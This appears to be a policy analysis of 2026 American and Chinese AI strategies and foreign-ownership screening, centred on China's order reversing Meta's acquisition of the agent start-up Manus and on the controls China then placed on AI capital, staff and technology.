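The strategy's main argument for AI leadership is that nobody knows which uses of a new technology will matter for security, or when, and the leading country is less likely to be surprised by a breakthrough. The strategy applies this argument to artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people, which it describes as a possible source of "fundamentally new opportunities and threats". The argument covers far more companies than weapons makers, because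 a developer with no military customers might still make the breakthrough.

### China's plan for 2026 to 2030

China adopted its current Five-Year Plan in March 2026. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) notes that it is the first since today's kind of AI became popular and since the United States and its partners restricted China's access to advanced chips.

China's emphasis on self-reliance reflects those restrictions. According to the *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, translated by EUCLERA, a project on Chinese legal reform, the government will take "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, basic software, machine tools and other fields where China depends on foreigners. The government wants its own high-performance AI chips and the software to run them, and expects national research spending to grow by more than 7 percent a year.

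The plan gives much more space to using AI than to inventing more general forms of it. The "AI+" programme is supposed to bring AI into factories, farms, hospitals, schools and government offices. Janes, the defence publisher, reports that the armed forces are also to move towards "intelligentised" warfare, with more AI, unmanned systems and networked information.

Chinese officials also seem more confident than they were. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) quotes the researcher Meicen Sun, who recalls that five years earlier Chinese science policymakers still thought in terms of catching up with the United States. The new plan aims for "a leading or co-leading position globally in more fields", which is milder than the American goal of unchallenged dominance. But the plan also seeks a "dominant position of technological development", so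 the two governments' ambitions may differ less than the first phrase suggests.

### Why relative position makes ownership matter

Suppose a country's security depends on the gap between its own AI capability, *h*, and its rival's, *r*. Its position is then *h* − *r*. If a company from the rival country buys one of its developers, the home country loses capability *a* and the rival gains *b*. The home country may win back *c* if the sellers invest the proceeds in other AI companies at home. The sale therefore changes its position by

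*c* − *a* − *b*.

None of these quantities depends on whether the developer has military customers. Lintel's models might only pick up soft objects, but its sale could still leave the home country in a weaker position if the forty people who made the models then sped up a rival's research.

A sale can fail this test even when both countries benefit. Suppose Vasa's money and factories make Lintel's team so productive that the rival gains ten points of capability, while the home country gains six from cheaper robots and from what the founders do next. The home country still loses four points relative to its rival. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz argued that this concern with relative gains is normal in international politics. He wrote that states that feel insecure have to ask which of them will gain more from a bargain, and may turn down one that would benefit both.

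This reasoning is strongest when there are only two rivals. Duncan Snidal showed in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that concern about relative gains weakens as the number of states grows, because a country that refuses good bargains with everyone falls behind those that accept them. The buyer's nationality therefore matters a great deal. If a Swedish company buys Lintel and gives it more chips, Sweden and Lintel's home country may both gain on a common rival.

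The argument also has no obvious limit. Universities, power stations and banks all affect how fast a country advances, and a government that protected everything that does so from foreign ownership would have few foreign investors left. The National Security Strategy's wording suggests one limit, since it objects to a rival becoming dangerously dominant, which is much more than making small gains.

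Another limit would be to guard only technologies in which a lead makes it easier to get further ahead. AI would qualify if better AI helps its owner build the next AI faster, because a small loss today would then become a large one later. But if rivals can still catch up within months, as DeepSeek did with OpenAI's first reasoning model, the loss from a single sale will often be temporary.

### The older grounds for blocking a deal

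Governments blocked foreign purchases of companies long before they had AI strategies. Theodore Moran's *Three Threats* (2009), a framework for American reviews, sorts the traditional worries into dependence on a foreign supplier, leakage of technology that someone could use to do harm, and infiltration for spying or sabotage. The table adds a fourth worry, a country's position relative to its rivals.

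| Ground | What the government fears | When Lintel's sale would raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | The new owner withholds something the country needs | Weapons plants rely on Lintel's software and have no substitute |
| Leakage | The buyer puts the technology to a harmful use | The models could also steer military drones |
| Infiltration | The owner spies on customers or sabotages them | Lintel's software runs in ports or power stations |
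| Relative position | The rival's AI industry gains on the home country's | Lintel's team would speed up the rival's research, whatever Lintel sells |

The best-known American cases mostly fit the older grounds. In 1990 President George H. W. Bush ordered a Chinese state aerospace company to sell Mamco, a Seattle maker of aircraft parts. In a 2006 dispute about infrastructure, members of Congress objected to a Dubai company's control of terminals at American ports.

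In 2018 President Trump blocked Broadcom, then based in Singapore, from taking over Qualcomm, an American chip designer. Broadcom was not Chinese, but CFIUS had warned that it might cut Qualcomm's research and so allow Chinese companies to take the lead in 5G, the mobile network standard. The United States had thus blocked a deal to protect its position relative to China before the AI strategies made this a general principle.

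Leadership is harder to argue about than the other security grounds. Reviewers can check whether a weapons plant has another supplier or whether a model can steer a drone, but a claim about two countries' relative position is a forecast of how their industries will develop, and a company can do little to disprove it. The concern is also harder to mitigate. A foreign owner can agree to keep its staff out of a sensitive building, but that kind of promise doesn't help if the government objects to a rival owning the developer's future models. The August 2026 strategy nevertheless calls for CFIUS to consider American technology leadership when it assesses a deal.

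China's goal of self-reliance also gives it a reason to restrict foreign ownership of its AI companies. When a foreign buyer takes over a Chinese developer, China has less technology under its own control. In 2026, Beijing issued new rules on AI capital, staff and technology.

Both governments also plan to support acquisitions. The White House plans to identify strategic acquisitions in the Western Hemisphere for American companies, and it wants to prevent competitors from outside the region from owning "strategically vital assets" there. China's Five-Year Plan gives a role to national acquisition funds.

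### Where the two doctrines part

The American and Chinese governments both regard AI as a source of economic and military strength, want secure supplies of chips, and want their armed forces to adopt civilian technology quickly. Both also want foreign researchers. China plans an immigration system for high-technology talent, and the American strategy of August 2026 promises to attract "top-tier global talent". Eight months earlier, however, the National Security Strategy had warned that seeking such talent could undercut American workers.

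The two governments expect different things from AI. The White House says general intelligence could be a turning point in national security. In the Chinese plan, "exploring pathways towards general AI" is one clause in a passage on AI models, and the stated goal is strategic advantage in "AI industrial applications". An American reviewer therefore has more reason to worry about a small laboratory with a promising research idea and no products. A Chinese official who follows the plan closely might worry more about the company whose software runs the country's factories.

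Private companies direct AI development more in the United States than in China, but the difference is shrinking. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) describes how Washington has moved from removing regulations to steering the industry. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company insisted on contract terms against autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The memorandum that replaced NSM-25 in June 2026 required contracts to prevent suppliers from disabling or materially altering AI systems used for national security without the government's approval.

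Analysts at Fudan, a state university in Shanghai, have some interest in showing that Washington directs companies too, but these events are on the public record. A federal court also issued an injunction against the Pentagon's label, and a Chinese company in a similar dispute would have much less hope of help from a court. Still, the Chinese plan gives companies a leading role in deciding what to research, so the common picture of a free American industry and a commanded Chinese one is too simple.

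American and Chinese strategy differ most clearly on foreign capital. The United States has rich allies and aims to speed up their investments if they keep their distance from its adversaries and accept security conditions. China has no comparable group of allied investors. Its plan promises to make equity and venture-capital investment easier for foreigners generally, which is hard to reconcile with its goal of self-reliance when the investment would give foreigners control of an AI developer.

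### Ding's case for diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that inventing a technology first makes a country powerful. *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) argues that general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, strengthen a country only as they spread throughout its economy. This diffusion takes decades and favours countries that train many ordinary engineers over those that merely have the most brilliant inventors.

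The book tests the idea on past industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries. A century later Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. The United States kept its position because computers spread more widely through its economy than through Japan's.

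If AI follows the same pattern, a country might lose little when a foreigner buys one developer, as long as its own companies can still buy good AI. The home country would suffer more if its factories never adopted robot software than if Lintel had a Swedish owner. Spending on training engineers would do more good than screening foreign buyers more strictly. China's "AI+" programme looks like an attempt to apply this logic, although Ding has also argued that China is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it.

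One reply is that a country cannot spread a technology if others withhold it. According to analysts at Fudan, the American government placed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models in June 2026, and the company switched them off worldwide. Foreign businesses that had built on those models immediately lost access. Open-weight models and competing suppliers reduce this risk, but a government that has seen this happen will want some domestic developers.

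The other difficulty is that the transitions Ding studied took decades, whereas a model that finds software vulnerabilities can give its owner a military advantage within weeks, before anyone else has adopted it. AI may also speed up invention itself, which machine tools did far less directly. Ding's argument is therefore more useful for predicting long-run economic strength than for showing that a short lead is harmless. Its most useful lesson for screening is that blocking a sale can slow a technology's spread, since foreign buyers often bring money and customers.

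### The security dilemma

Another criticism is that pursuing leadership is self-defeating. In a security dilemma, a term the political scientist John Herz introduced in 1950, one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. They respond in kind, and every state may end up less secure than before. Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) argues that the dilemma is worse when attack is easier than defence and when states cannot tell each other's defensive measures from offensive ones.

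Offensive and defensive uses of AI are unusually hard to tell apart. A model's owner can use it to find software flaws and then either repair or exploit them, and a data centre looks the same from outside in either case. The official texts also show each side reacting to the other. China's planners cited foreign strategies in 2017, the American commission cited China's ambition in 2021, and American chip controls then gave Beijing a stronger case for self-reliance. A Fudan University analysis predicts that faster military use of AI in one country will push others to catch up, and warns that there are no mature channels for crisis communication about military AI. The analysis is about the United States, but its reasoning applies equally to China's "intelligentised" warfare.

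Leadership in AI, unlike safety from attack, is a goal that two rival countries cannot both achieve. A government that blocks the sale of a company because it supplies the air force asks its rival to accept one exception to open investment. If it blocks a sale to stay ahead instead, it signals that it intends to keep its rival behind, which gives the rival more reason to build its own industry and close its companies to foreigners.

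Defenders of ownership controls can answer that refusing to sell a company doesn't threaten anyone the way a new missile does. A country that held back while its rival carried on might also leave itself exposed. The White House accepts mutual restraint in some areas, citing the bans on biological and chemical weapons, as long as the United States stays ready to compete if others break the agreement. Those bans cover specific types of weapons, but it is hard to see what an agreement not to seek leadership in AI would forbid, or how anyone would verify it.

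### Is China racing for general intelligence?

The American idea of an AI race assumes that China is pursuing the same goal. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge challenged this in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), arguing that there was little evidence of a Chinese race for general intelligence and that believing in one could provoke it. China's Five-Year Plan gives some support to his view, since it devotes many pages to applications and very little space to general AI.

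Other evidence points to Chinese interest in general intelligence. EUCLERA's translation includes a goal to build "a brain-inspired general intelligence system" and feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, which would be useful for training very large models. The leaders of DeepSeek and Alibaba have publicly named general intelligence as their aim. A published plan is also poor evidence about secret programmes, or about what a government would do if one of its companies came close to building general intelligence.

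The evidence suggests that the state wants industrial results now and is keeping the other option open while its companies explore it. That weakens the case for emergency measures based on a deadline. It weakens the argument about ownership less, because that argument requires only that AI capability matter for national power, with or without a deadline.

### The summits of 2026

Despite their rivalry, the two governments are discussing limits. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced regular talks on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel could provide some of the crisis communication that Fudan's analysts found missing.

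Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while in the Chinese account, AI should remain "always under human control". Voice of America reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this agreement.

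These commitments are modest and concern how the two countries use AI rather than which one leads in it. The new American licence rule for chips in foreign data centres took effect in the same month.

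## China's reversal of Meta's purchase of Manus

In April 2026 the Chinese government ordered Meta, the American owner of Facebook and Instagram, to give up Manus, a start-up it had bought four months earlier for at least $2 billion. Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself, such as researching a market and writing up the results. Its founders started the business in China but moved it to Singapore before selling it, so both the buyer and the company sold were formally foreign. According to the law firm O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), this was the first time China had ordered the reversal of a completed deal under its 2021 security review rules.

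### From Wuhan to Singapore

Xiao Hong, the chief executive of Manus, started an earlier company in Wuhan around 2015. According to Chambers and Partners' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, an analysis by a Chinese disputes lawyer, his next company, Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, dates from April 2022, and its engineers developed the early version of Manus. The analysis dates a Singapore company, Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd., to around 2023. Google's app store lists the Singapore company as the developer of the Manus agent.

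Manus released the agent to invited users on 6 March 2025, and Chinese state media celebrated the company as the country's next DeepSeek. That spring it raised $75 million in a round led by Benchmark, an American venture-capital firm. The US government asked questions about Benchmark's investment.

The company then left China. It had about 120 employees there, according to AI在线's *Manus AI Official Website and Social Media Undergo Changes*. It laid off some of them and moved its core engineers to Singapore. It also cleared its Chinese social media accounts and dropped a planned partnership with Tongyi Qianwen, Alibaba's AI model. A former employee quoted in City News Service's *China's AI agent Manus relocates HQ to Singapore* expected no offices or business teams to remain in China. By December 2025 Manus had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco. Its subscriptions were bringing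 in more than $100 million a year, and *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* puts their growth at 20 percent a month.

O'Melveny describes redomiciling, or moving a company's legal seat to another country, as a way for Chinese technology companies to cope with conflicting American and Chinese restrictions. Manus also had a practical reason to move, because it built its product on Western models, and leading American developers do not offer theirs in China. The Singapore company had already existed for about two years, so the 2025 move involved little legal change and was mainly a relocation of engineers.

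### The sale and the Chinese inquiry

Manus announced on 29 December 2025 that it was joining Meta. Neither company published a price, and press estimates ranged from $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Even the lower figure is about $19 million per employee and 20 times Manus's annual subscription revenue.

Meta promised that no Chinese investor would keep a stake and that Manus would end its operations in China, according to the Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). The promise addressed American worries about Chinese owners, but it must have confirmed to the Chinese government that China would keep no part of the company.

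The sale closed immediately, so Chinese officials had no chance to stop it beforehand. On 8 January 2026 He Yadong, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry, said the ministry and other departments would assess the purchase under the rules on export controls, technology trade and outbound investment, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM responds to Meta-Manus deal*. The spokesman also stressed that the government supported companies' lawful business abroad.

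Geopolitechs wrote that China might not punish Manus in the end, because the company seemed to have left the country completely. But Trivium China, a research firm, had warned in January that the government would intervene.

In March the inquiry extended to the founders. Botcrawl's *Meta Cuts Ties With Manus After China Orders Reversal* states that officials summoned Xiao and a co-founder, Ji Yichao, to Beijing for talks and later barred them from leaving China. According to Chambers and Partners' more careful account of the original *Wall Street Journal* report of 26 March, officials interviewed two executives and advised them not to leave the country for the time being, but did not impose a formal exit ban. A week later, the commerce ministry said it was not aware of the matter.

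The exit ban is reported but unconfirmed. The difference between a ban and official advice not to travel may have mattered little to the two founders, who had good reason to follow such advice while their company was under investigation. If the reports are right, the Chinese government had strong leverage over the deal before it issued any order, because two of the people who ran the company were in Beijing. It had no direct power over the company's shares, since the company was based in Singapore.

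### The order of 27 April

The order, a single sentence in English, came from the office inside the NDRC that reviews foreign investments. Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) reports that the office prohibited the foreign investment "in accordance with laws and regulations" and told the parties to revoke the deal. The office did not name the parties or give reasons. Under Chinese law, neither a higher agency nor a court can review the decision.

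Most of what commentators have written about the case is therefore inference, some of it well founded.

| | In the published order | Inferred by lawyers and analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | The security review office issued it | The office treated the purchase as an indirect foreign investment in China |
| What it covers | The foreign acquisition of Manus | The whole business, including its earlier move out of China |
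| What the parties must do | Revoke the deal | Return the shares and, as far as possible, separate the data, staff and systems |
| Reasons | None | Technology, data, staff, evasion of Chinese rules and rivalry with the United States |

Chambers and Partners also infers that the two sides talked before the order. The review rules let a company explain its deal, change it, withdraw it or accept conditions, so a ban usually means such talks have failed. The inference is plausible, and the March interviews could have been part of the process, but the published decision does not confirm it.

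### Why China used the security review

Chinese officials could have used several laws, and at first the press expected them to use export controls. The *Financial Times* reported in January that the commerce ministry was examining whether Manus had needed an export licence to move its staff and technology to Singapore. According to O'Melveny, rules on technology exports and on sending data abroad do not let regulators reverse a change of ownership, so a finding that Manus had exported code illegally would have left Meta as the owner.

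It was also doubtful that Manus had broken the export rules. China's list of restricted technologies has an entry for information processing, but according to Chambers and Partners, the entry's controls on speech recognition, speech synthesis and AI interaction apply only to technology designed specifically for Chinese or minority languages. An agent that serves mostly foreign customers might not be covered.

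Under competition law, China's market regulator can intervene in a merger that is too small to need notification, but it must have evidence of harm to competition and publish a reasoned decision. Such evidence would have been hard to find for Manus, which had just withdrawn from the Chinese market.

The security review avoided these difficulties. Article 12 of the rules allows the office to order the parties to dispose of shares or assets and restore the situation that existed before the investment, even after a deal has closed. The office did not have to prove harm to competition, identify a restricted technology or explain its decision.

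The investment review's weakness was enforcement. Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* notes that neither company was in China, so it was unclear what would happen if they refused to comply. Violating export controls, however, can lead to criminal charges. Although the eventual order did not rest on the January export-control inquiry, the inquiry may have helped because the founders could not rule out such charges if they refused. Meta also had Chinese business to protect, because many Chinese exporters advertise on its platforms.

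### How China claimed a Singapore company

The review rules apply to foreign investment within China. Meta bought a Singapore company whose staff worked in Singapore, Japan and the United States. The NDRC has not explained how the rules reached that purchase. Chambers and Partners reconstructs the reasoning roughly like this:

1. Engineers in Beijing developed the early version of Manus, and Xiao still held 28 percent of the Beijing company in early 2025. The business therefore had a real base in China.
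2. The product, the technology and the core team stayed much the same when they moved to Singapore, so regulators could treat the business as continuous.
3. China's Foreign Investment Law covers investments that foreigners make in the country "directly or indirectly". By buying the Singapore company, Meta indirectly acquired a business with Chinese roots.
4. Meta gained control of that business, which fell within a listed field such as key technologies.

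The third step is the most doubtful. If Manus had really ended its Chinese operations, it is hard to say what in China Meta was investing in. Trivium suggests Beijing could argue either that the original company still had a presence in the country, or that the technology should never have left and so China had never lost its authority over it.

The government's choice between these theories matters a great deal to other founders. Under the first, a founder who closed every Chinese company and moved everyone out could eventually sell to any buyer. The second has no obvious end date, so a company might still count as Chinese for this purpose long after its last employee had left Beijing.

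Later events give the first theory some support. When Manus announced new funding in October 2026, Ke Yang (2026) named the Beijing company as Manus's parent in *Manus完成新一轮融资 博裕投资、IDG资本领投*, so that company evidently survived. But it may have become the parent only during the separation from Meta, and its existence in October is weak evidence of what it owned in December 2025.

#### The word "project"

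In the translations by O'Melveny and Chambers and Partners, the office prohibited the foreign acquisition of the Manus "project", although it could have named the Singapore company. Both take the word "project" as a sign that the office was concerned with the technology and people behind the legal entity, more than the entity itself.

The word "project" may not be strong evidence. In Xinhua's English version, the office prohibited investment in "the Manus acquisition project", where "project" refers to the deal itself. The translation in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026) does not use the word. Chinese planning agencies commonly call any investment that comes before them a project, so the NDRC may have used the term out of habit.

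The lawyers' broader conclusion doesn't depend on the translation. Manus had its headquarters, main operating company and core staff outside China, and the office still reversed the sale. Zhou calls the principle "substance over form", meaning that regulators give more weight to where the technology, founders and engineering skill came from than to where the company is registered.

This makes the rule hard to evade, but also hard to apply in advance. Suppose a founder writes a prototype in Beijing, moves to Singapore a month later and hires every engineer there, so that almost all the company's value arises outside China. It is unclear from the Manus decision whether the company's sale would need Chinese approval. A company that Chinese founders set up in Singapore from the start should be safer under the Chambers and Partners reconstruction, which relies on work done in China rather than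 on anyone's nationality.

### What Meta would have gained

China Money Network's *Tencent Enters Talks to Acquire Manus After Meta’s Deal Falls Through* (2026) describes the product that made Manus known as an agent framework, the software around a model, which Manus ran on existing Western language models rather than one of its own.

Such an agent works in a loop. A model first breaks the user's request into steps. The framework gives the model a virtual computer on which it can open web pages, run programs and edit files. After each step, the framework returns the result to the model, which chooses what to do next, until the task is finished. Much of the engineering is choosing a model for each step, deciding how much of the earlier work to include in the model's input, and detecting its mistakes.

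Meta thus acquired no leading model weights, which are the asset that policymakers usually worry about most. It got four other things.

Meta began building Manus's technology into its chatbots and Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. According to Zhou's analysis, the agent's value lies mainly in its algorithms, its architecture and the way it coordinates several models.

Manus's engineers had built an agent that people would pay for, and they moved into Meta's offices in Singapore. Meta already had money, chips and researchers who trained models, but a team experienced in running agents at large scale would have saved it time.

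According to Toolnavs, Manus announced in December that it had processed more than 147 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and created more than 80 million virtual computers. Records of this activity would help a company that trains its own models, as Meta does, because they show which plans worked and where agents got stuck. But model suppliers usually forbid customers to use outputs to train competing models, so Meta might not have been free to use all of these records.

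Meta would also have directed the team's future work, which may have been worth more than the existing agent because the software changes so quickly. In September 2026, after the separation, Manus released a second version built on a new framework called Cascade, which Meta would have owned if China had let the sale stand. Zhang Yaqi reports in *Manus母公司蝴蝶效应完成逾5亿美元融资，腾讯、红杉中国跟投* that in the company's internal tests, Cascade used 23.2 percent fewer tokens than the old system, finished tasks in 28.2 percent less time and cost 32 percent less to run.

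User data seems a weaker ground for the order. Zhou suspects that regulators worried about large amounts of data connected to China, but Manus sold mainly to customers abroad and stores their data in the United States and Singapore. Some development data from its early days in Beijing may have been sensitive, though there is no public evidence of this.

The capability at stake was therefore real but fairly modest. Nobody could have learned from Manus how to train a leading language model. A sale of DeepSeek, which trains its own models, would have transferred much more capability. Manus's suppliers were also becoming its rivals. Zhang notes that OpenAI and Anthropic now build agents into their main products and that free open-source agents keep improving, which leaves less room for an independent company.

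China had lost most of what Manus could offer it before Meta got involved. From the summer of 2025, the engineers worked abroad, used American models and served foreign customers. The sale benefited an American rival and made China's earlier loss much harder to reverse. But the sale by itself took little out of China, which may explain why regulators treated it and the company's move abroad as one event.

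### Taking the companies apart

Meta said that the deal had "complied fully with applicable law", but it did not publicly fight the order. *Meta Starts Unwinding Manus Deal by Splitting Operations, Data* (Fan and Griffin, 2026) reports that from the beginning of June, Meta barred Manus's staff from its internal data systems and stopped its own employees from using Manus for internal projects. In a memo, Meta said it was "sunsetting" Manus and told staff to start no new work on the service and to move existing projects to Meta's systems.

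Separating the finances was harder because Meta had already paid the earlier investors, including Tencent, the Chinese group that owns WeChat, and the venture firms ZhenFund and HSG. Someone had to buy the company back. The three founders considered raising about $1 billion towards the purchase. By July, a group of the earlier investors was discussing buying Manus at the $2 billion valuation Meta had agreed to, according to *Tencent in talks to become Manus’ largest shareholder* (Dina, 2026). Tencent would hold the largest stake but not a majority.

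On those terms, Meta would have recovered what it paid but gained nothing from Manus's growth. Manus's annual revenue rate had risen from $100 million at the time of the sale to about $500 million by June, and the investors who put money in that autumn valued the company at about $4 billion. Meta may have given up a gain of around $2 billion, although the final terms of its exit are not public. Meta probably contributed to Manus's growth. ifeng Tech's *消息称腾讯洽谈欲成为Manus最大股东* (2026) reports that people close to the talks doubted Manus could grow as fast without Meta's platforms.

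On 11 August Manus announced that it would become independent again and delete some users' data. According to Manus' *Service Change Overview* (2026), affected customers who had joined before the sale lost the tasks they had created since 29 December 2025, the day Meta bought the company. People who had opened or altered an account after that date lost the whole account. Customers could make a backup until the morning of 23 August and restore it from 25 August.

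The deletion removed very little permanently. Affected customers who followed the instructions lost access for two days, then had the same files on the servers of an independent Manus. The company attributed the deletion to rules in "specific jurisdictions" without naming China, so privacy laws elsewhere may have been part of the reason. The announcement covered only customers' Manus accounts, not any code or records that Meta had copied to its own systems.

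Manus formally resumed independent operations on 1 September, and TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reports that the original founders were again in charge.

### What the order could recover

The security review rules require the parties to restore the situation that existed before the investment. This is possible, though expensive, for shares, but mostly impossible for an AI developer's knowledge, because no order can make engineers forget what they learned. Meta's engineers had about five months between the purchase and the data barrier to use Manus's tools, read its code and work alongside its staff. The British laser builders whom Collins studied needed contact with people who already had a working laser, and five months in shared offices would give engineers many chances to learn this way.

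China was more successful at keeping the team. Yang Liang (2026), in *Manus官宣5亿美元新一轮融资*, quotes someone close to the company as saying that the team had changed little. That person has an interest in saying so, but the claim is consistent with the release of a new framework within a month of independence. Many employees often leave after an ordinary takeover, so the founders' decision to stay probably mattered as much as the order to reverse the purchase.

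The reversal therefore left Meta roughly where it would be if it had copied a rival's methods once. It may keep what it learned by mid-2026, but it no longer directs the team or owns what the team makes next. If the ability to develop products is worth more than any one product, China blocked the more valuable part of the transfer after Meta had already received the less valuable part.

The order came almost four months after the sale, and Meta took another five weeks to complete the operational split. A quicker order would have left Meta with less. If China had reviewed the deal before it closed, Manus and Meta would ideally have shared no code. O'Melveny suggests that parties to such deals consider approaching the NDRC in advance, to guard against an order after closing.

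#### Who owns Manus now

Manus announced on 8 October that it had raised more than $500 million. The investment firms Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the round, and Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund also took part, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) (the title gives the sum in Singapore dollars). At a valuation of about $4 billion, that sum would buy between a ninth and an eighth of the company. Manus has not published a list of shareholders, so it is unclear whether Tencent became the largest shareholder or how much the founders hold.

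After the reversal, Manus had closer ties to China than it had just before the sale, when it was a Singapore business that had broken off its Chinese partnerships. By October 2026 its named parent was in Beijing, and it was advertising 17 jobs, all of them there. It was also building a team for a Chinese product and working with Chinese model developers. AsiaOne relays a report that Manus was considering a joint-venture structure incorporated in China to prepare for a Hong Kong share listing in 2027 or later. The published order required none of this, but a company that wants to list in Hong Kong may have to satisfy the government that reversed its sale, and moving closer to China is a sensible way to do so.

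### Security and the other explanations

Since the NDRC published no reasons, its motive has to be judged from the facts of the case and from what happened afterwards.

The traditional security grounds don't fit this case well. Manus had withdrawn from China, so Chinese factories did not depend on it and Meta could hardly have used it to spy on Chinese customers. Nor is there public evidence that the agent could do anything dangerous that American companies' own models couldn't already do. The remaining ground is relative position, meaning that the sale of a leading Chinese agent company to an American giant would have strengthened the United States in a field that both governments consider strategic. Zhou thinks this was perhaps the most important ground.

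That reasoning is close to industrial policy, and the Chinese lawyer writing for Chambers and Partners makes the industrial case openly. In this argument, start-ups use China's data, cheap electricity and relatively inexpensive engineers to build a product, then move their legal seat abroad and sell to an American company, which may even be buying to remove a future competitor. If this happened often, China would bear much of the cost of training AI teams and get little of the benefit.

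The outcome fits this explanation well, because Manus now has new Chinese funding and is hiring in Beijing. Zhou compares the case with a precedent outside high technology, Coca-Cola's failed attempt to buy the Chinese juice maker Huiyuan. But a government can have both motives at once, and when it defines security as keeping its industry ahead, evidence is unlikely to distinguish them.

There is less evidence that Beijing used Manus as a bargaining chip. In January, Zhang and Xing (2026) wrote in *China Reviews Meta’s $2bn Acquisition of AI Platform Manus* that the review could give Beijing leverage over the deal, which is a narrower claim than saying it could give Beijing leverage over the United States. If Beijing had wanted to trade its approval for an American concession at a summit, it would have had reason to keep the case open. Instead it issued a final order in April, and Manus was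 independent again by the start of September, the month the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI. Beijing might still have meant the order as a show of strength before negotiations, but no public evidence supports that over the simpler explanations.

Deterrence explains why China would reverse the sale even though Manus's technology was of modest value. Trivium asks what would stop a more important company, such as DeepSeek, from following the same route if the government let the sale stand. On that view, the reversal made sense despite some damage to China's reputation with investors, because it would discourage other founders from attempting similar sales. The one-sentence order adds to the deterrent because founders can't tell from it which link to China was decisive and so have to worry about all of them.

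The same uncertainty could also hurt China. Trivium warns that a harsh approach may encourage founders to move abroad earlier or to avoid starting companies in China at all. Manus became vulnerable partly because its engineers had worked in Beijing for years before they left. To avoid that risk, a founder might now hire the first engineer in Singapore, and China would then lose the company's early years as well as the sale.

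## China's 2026 controls on AI capital, staff and technology

Between April and October 2026, Chinese authorities took steps to control three ways an AI developer's capacity can leave the country without a takeover: a founder moves the head office, an engineer takes a job overseas, or a foreign customer installs a copy of the model. Manus's engineers had already been abroad for most of a year when China reversed the company's sale. The authorities also took steps to control small foreign stakes, which can give investors influence over a developer.

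Two of the steps are regulations in force and one is a draft. Journalists learned of the other three from unnamed sources.

| Measure | Date | Status | Who must comply | What it protects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval for American investment | Reported 24 April | Unpublished guidance | Moonshot AI, StepFun, ByteDance and others | Control of the company and its plans |
| Approval for foreign travel | Reported 26 May | Unpublished restriction | Top AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek | Staff |
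| Outbound investment regulation | In force 1 July | Binding | Companies, organisations and residents in China | The company as a whole, and know-how that staff take abroad |
| Limits on foreign access to top models | Reported 8 July | Under discussion | Leading developers | The most advanced models |
| Exit-and-entry regulation | In force 15 September | Binding | Chinese citizens who break technology-export rules | Staff and their know-how |
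| Export controls on 23 AI technologies | Proposed 16 October | Draft, with registration already compulsory | Exporters of the listed technologies | Models, agents and methods |

### American investors

The guidance on American money became public three days before the Manus order. According to Bloomberg Law's *China to Curb US Investment in Tech Companies After Meta Deal* (2026), the NDRC and other agencies had told several private technology companies to refuse American capital in funding rounds unless the government explicitly approved it. One was Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models and was considering a share listing. Reuters relayed a report that StepFun, another AI start-up, and ByteDance, TikTok's owner, had also received instructions, but could not immediately verify it.

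The instruction to ByteDance concerned secondary sales, in which an existing shareholder, such as an early employee, sells shares to someone else. The company receives no money from such a sale, so the government was probably more concerned about who owns ByteDance than about the company coming to depend on American funding.

Even a small shareholder may get a board seat or regular reports on research, which is why the American government reviews some minority stakes. Venture-capital funds also have to sell their holdings eventually, and a large American technology company may be the highest bidder. If a start-up has no American investors, fewer of its shareholders are likely to push for such a sale.

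Officials can issue unpublished guidance quickly, but companies then have to guess at its limits. For example, it is unclear whether money from a Singapore fund that invests for American pension funds would count as American. European and Gulf investors seem unaffected. Officials apparently wanted to go further. At meetings that summer, they raised the possibility of new restrictions on who may fund Chinese AI start-ups, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026).

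### Companies that move abroad

The State Council's regulation on outbound investment, Order No. 837, covers investments that people and companies in China make abroad. Law firms date it differently because they count different steps. The State Council approved it on 17 April, according to Reed Smith (2026). Haynes Boone's *China's First Overarching Outbound Investment Regulation* (2026) says it was promulgated on 5 May, probably the day the premier signed it. Pillsbury gives 1 June, the day the text became public. All three say it took effect on 1 July.

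Geopolitechs' *The End of "Business Only" Overseas Expansion* notes that the regulation took more than a year to draft and that neither its text nor the official explanation mentions any specific case. Drafting therefore began before Meta bought Manus, although the sale may have added urgency.

If a founder living in Hangzhou sets up a company in Singapore and puts their code and savings into it, this counts as an outbound investment, because the regulation treats individual residents as investors and covers anyone who gains control of a foreign company by contributing assets. If the founder later sells the company to an American buyer, the NDRC and the commerce ministry can review that sale too. Article 15 gives them power over "transfers or disposals" of assets connected with an outbound investment if these may affect national security.

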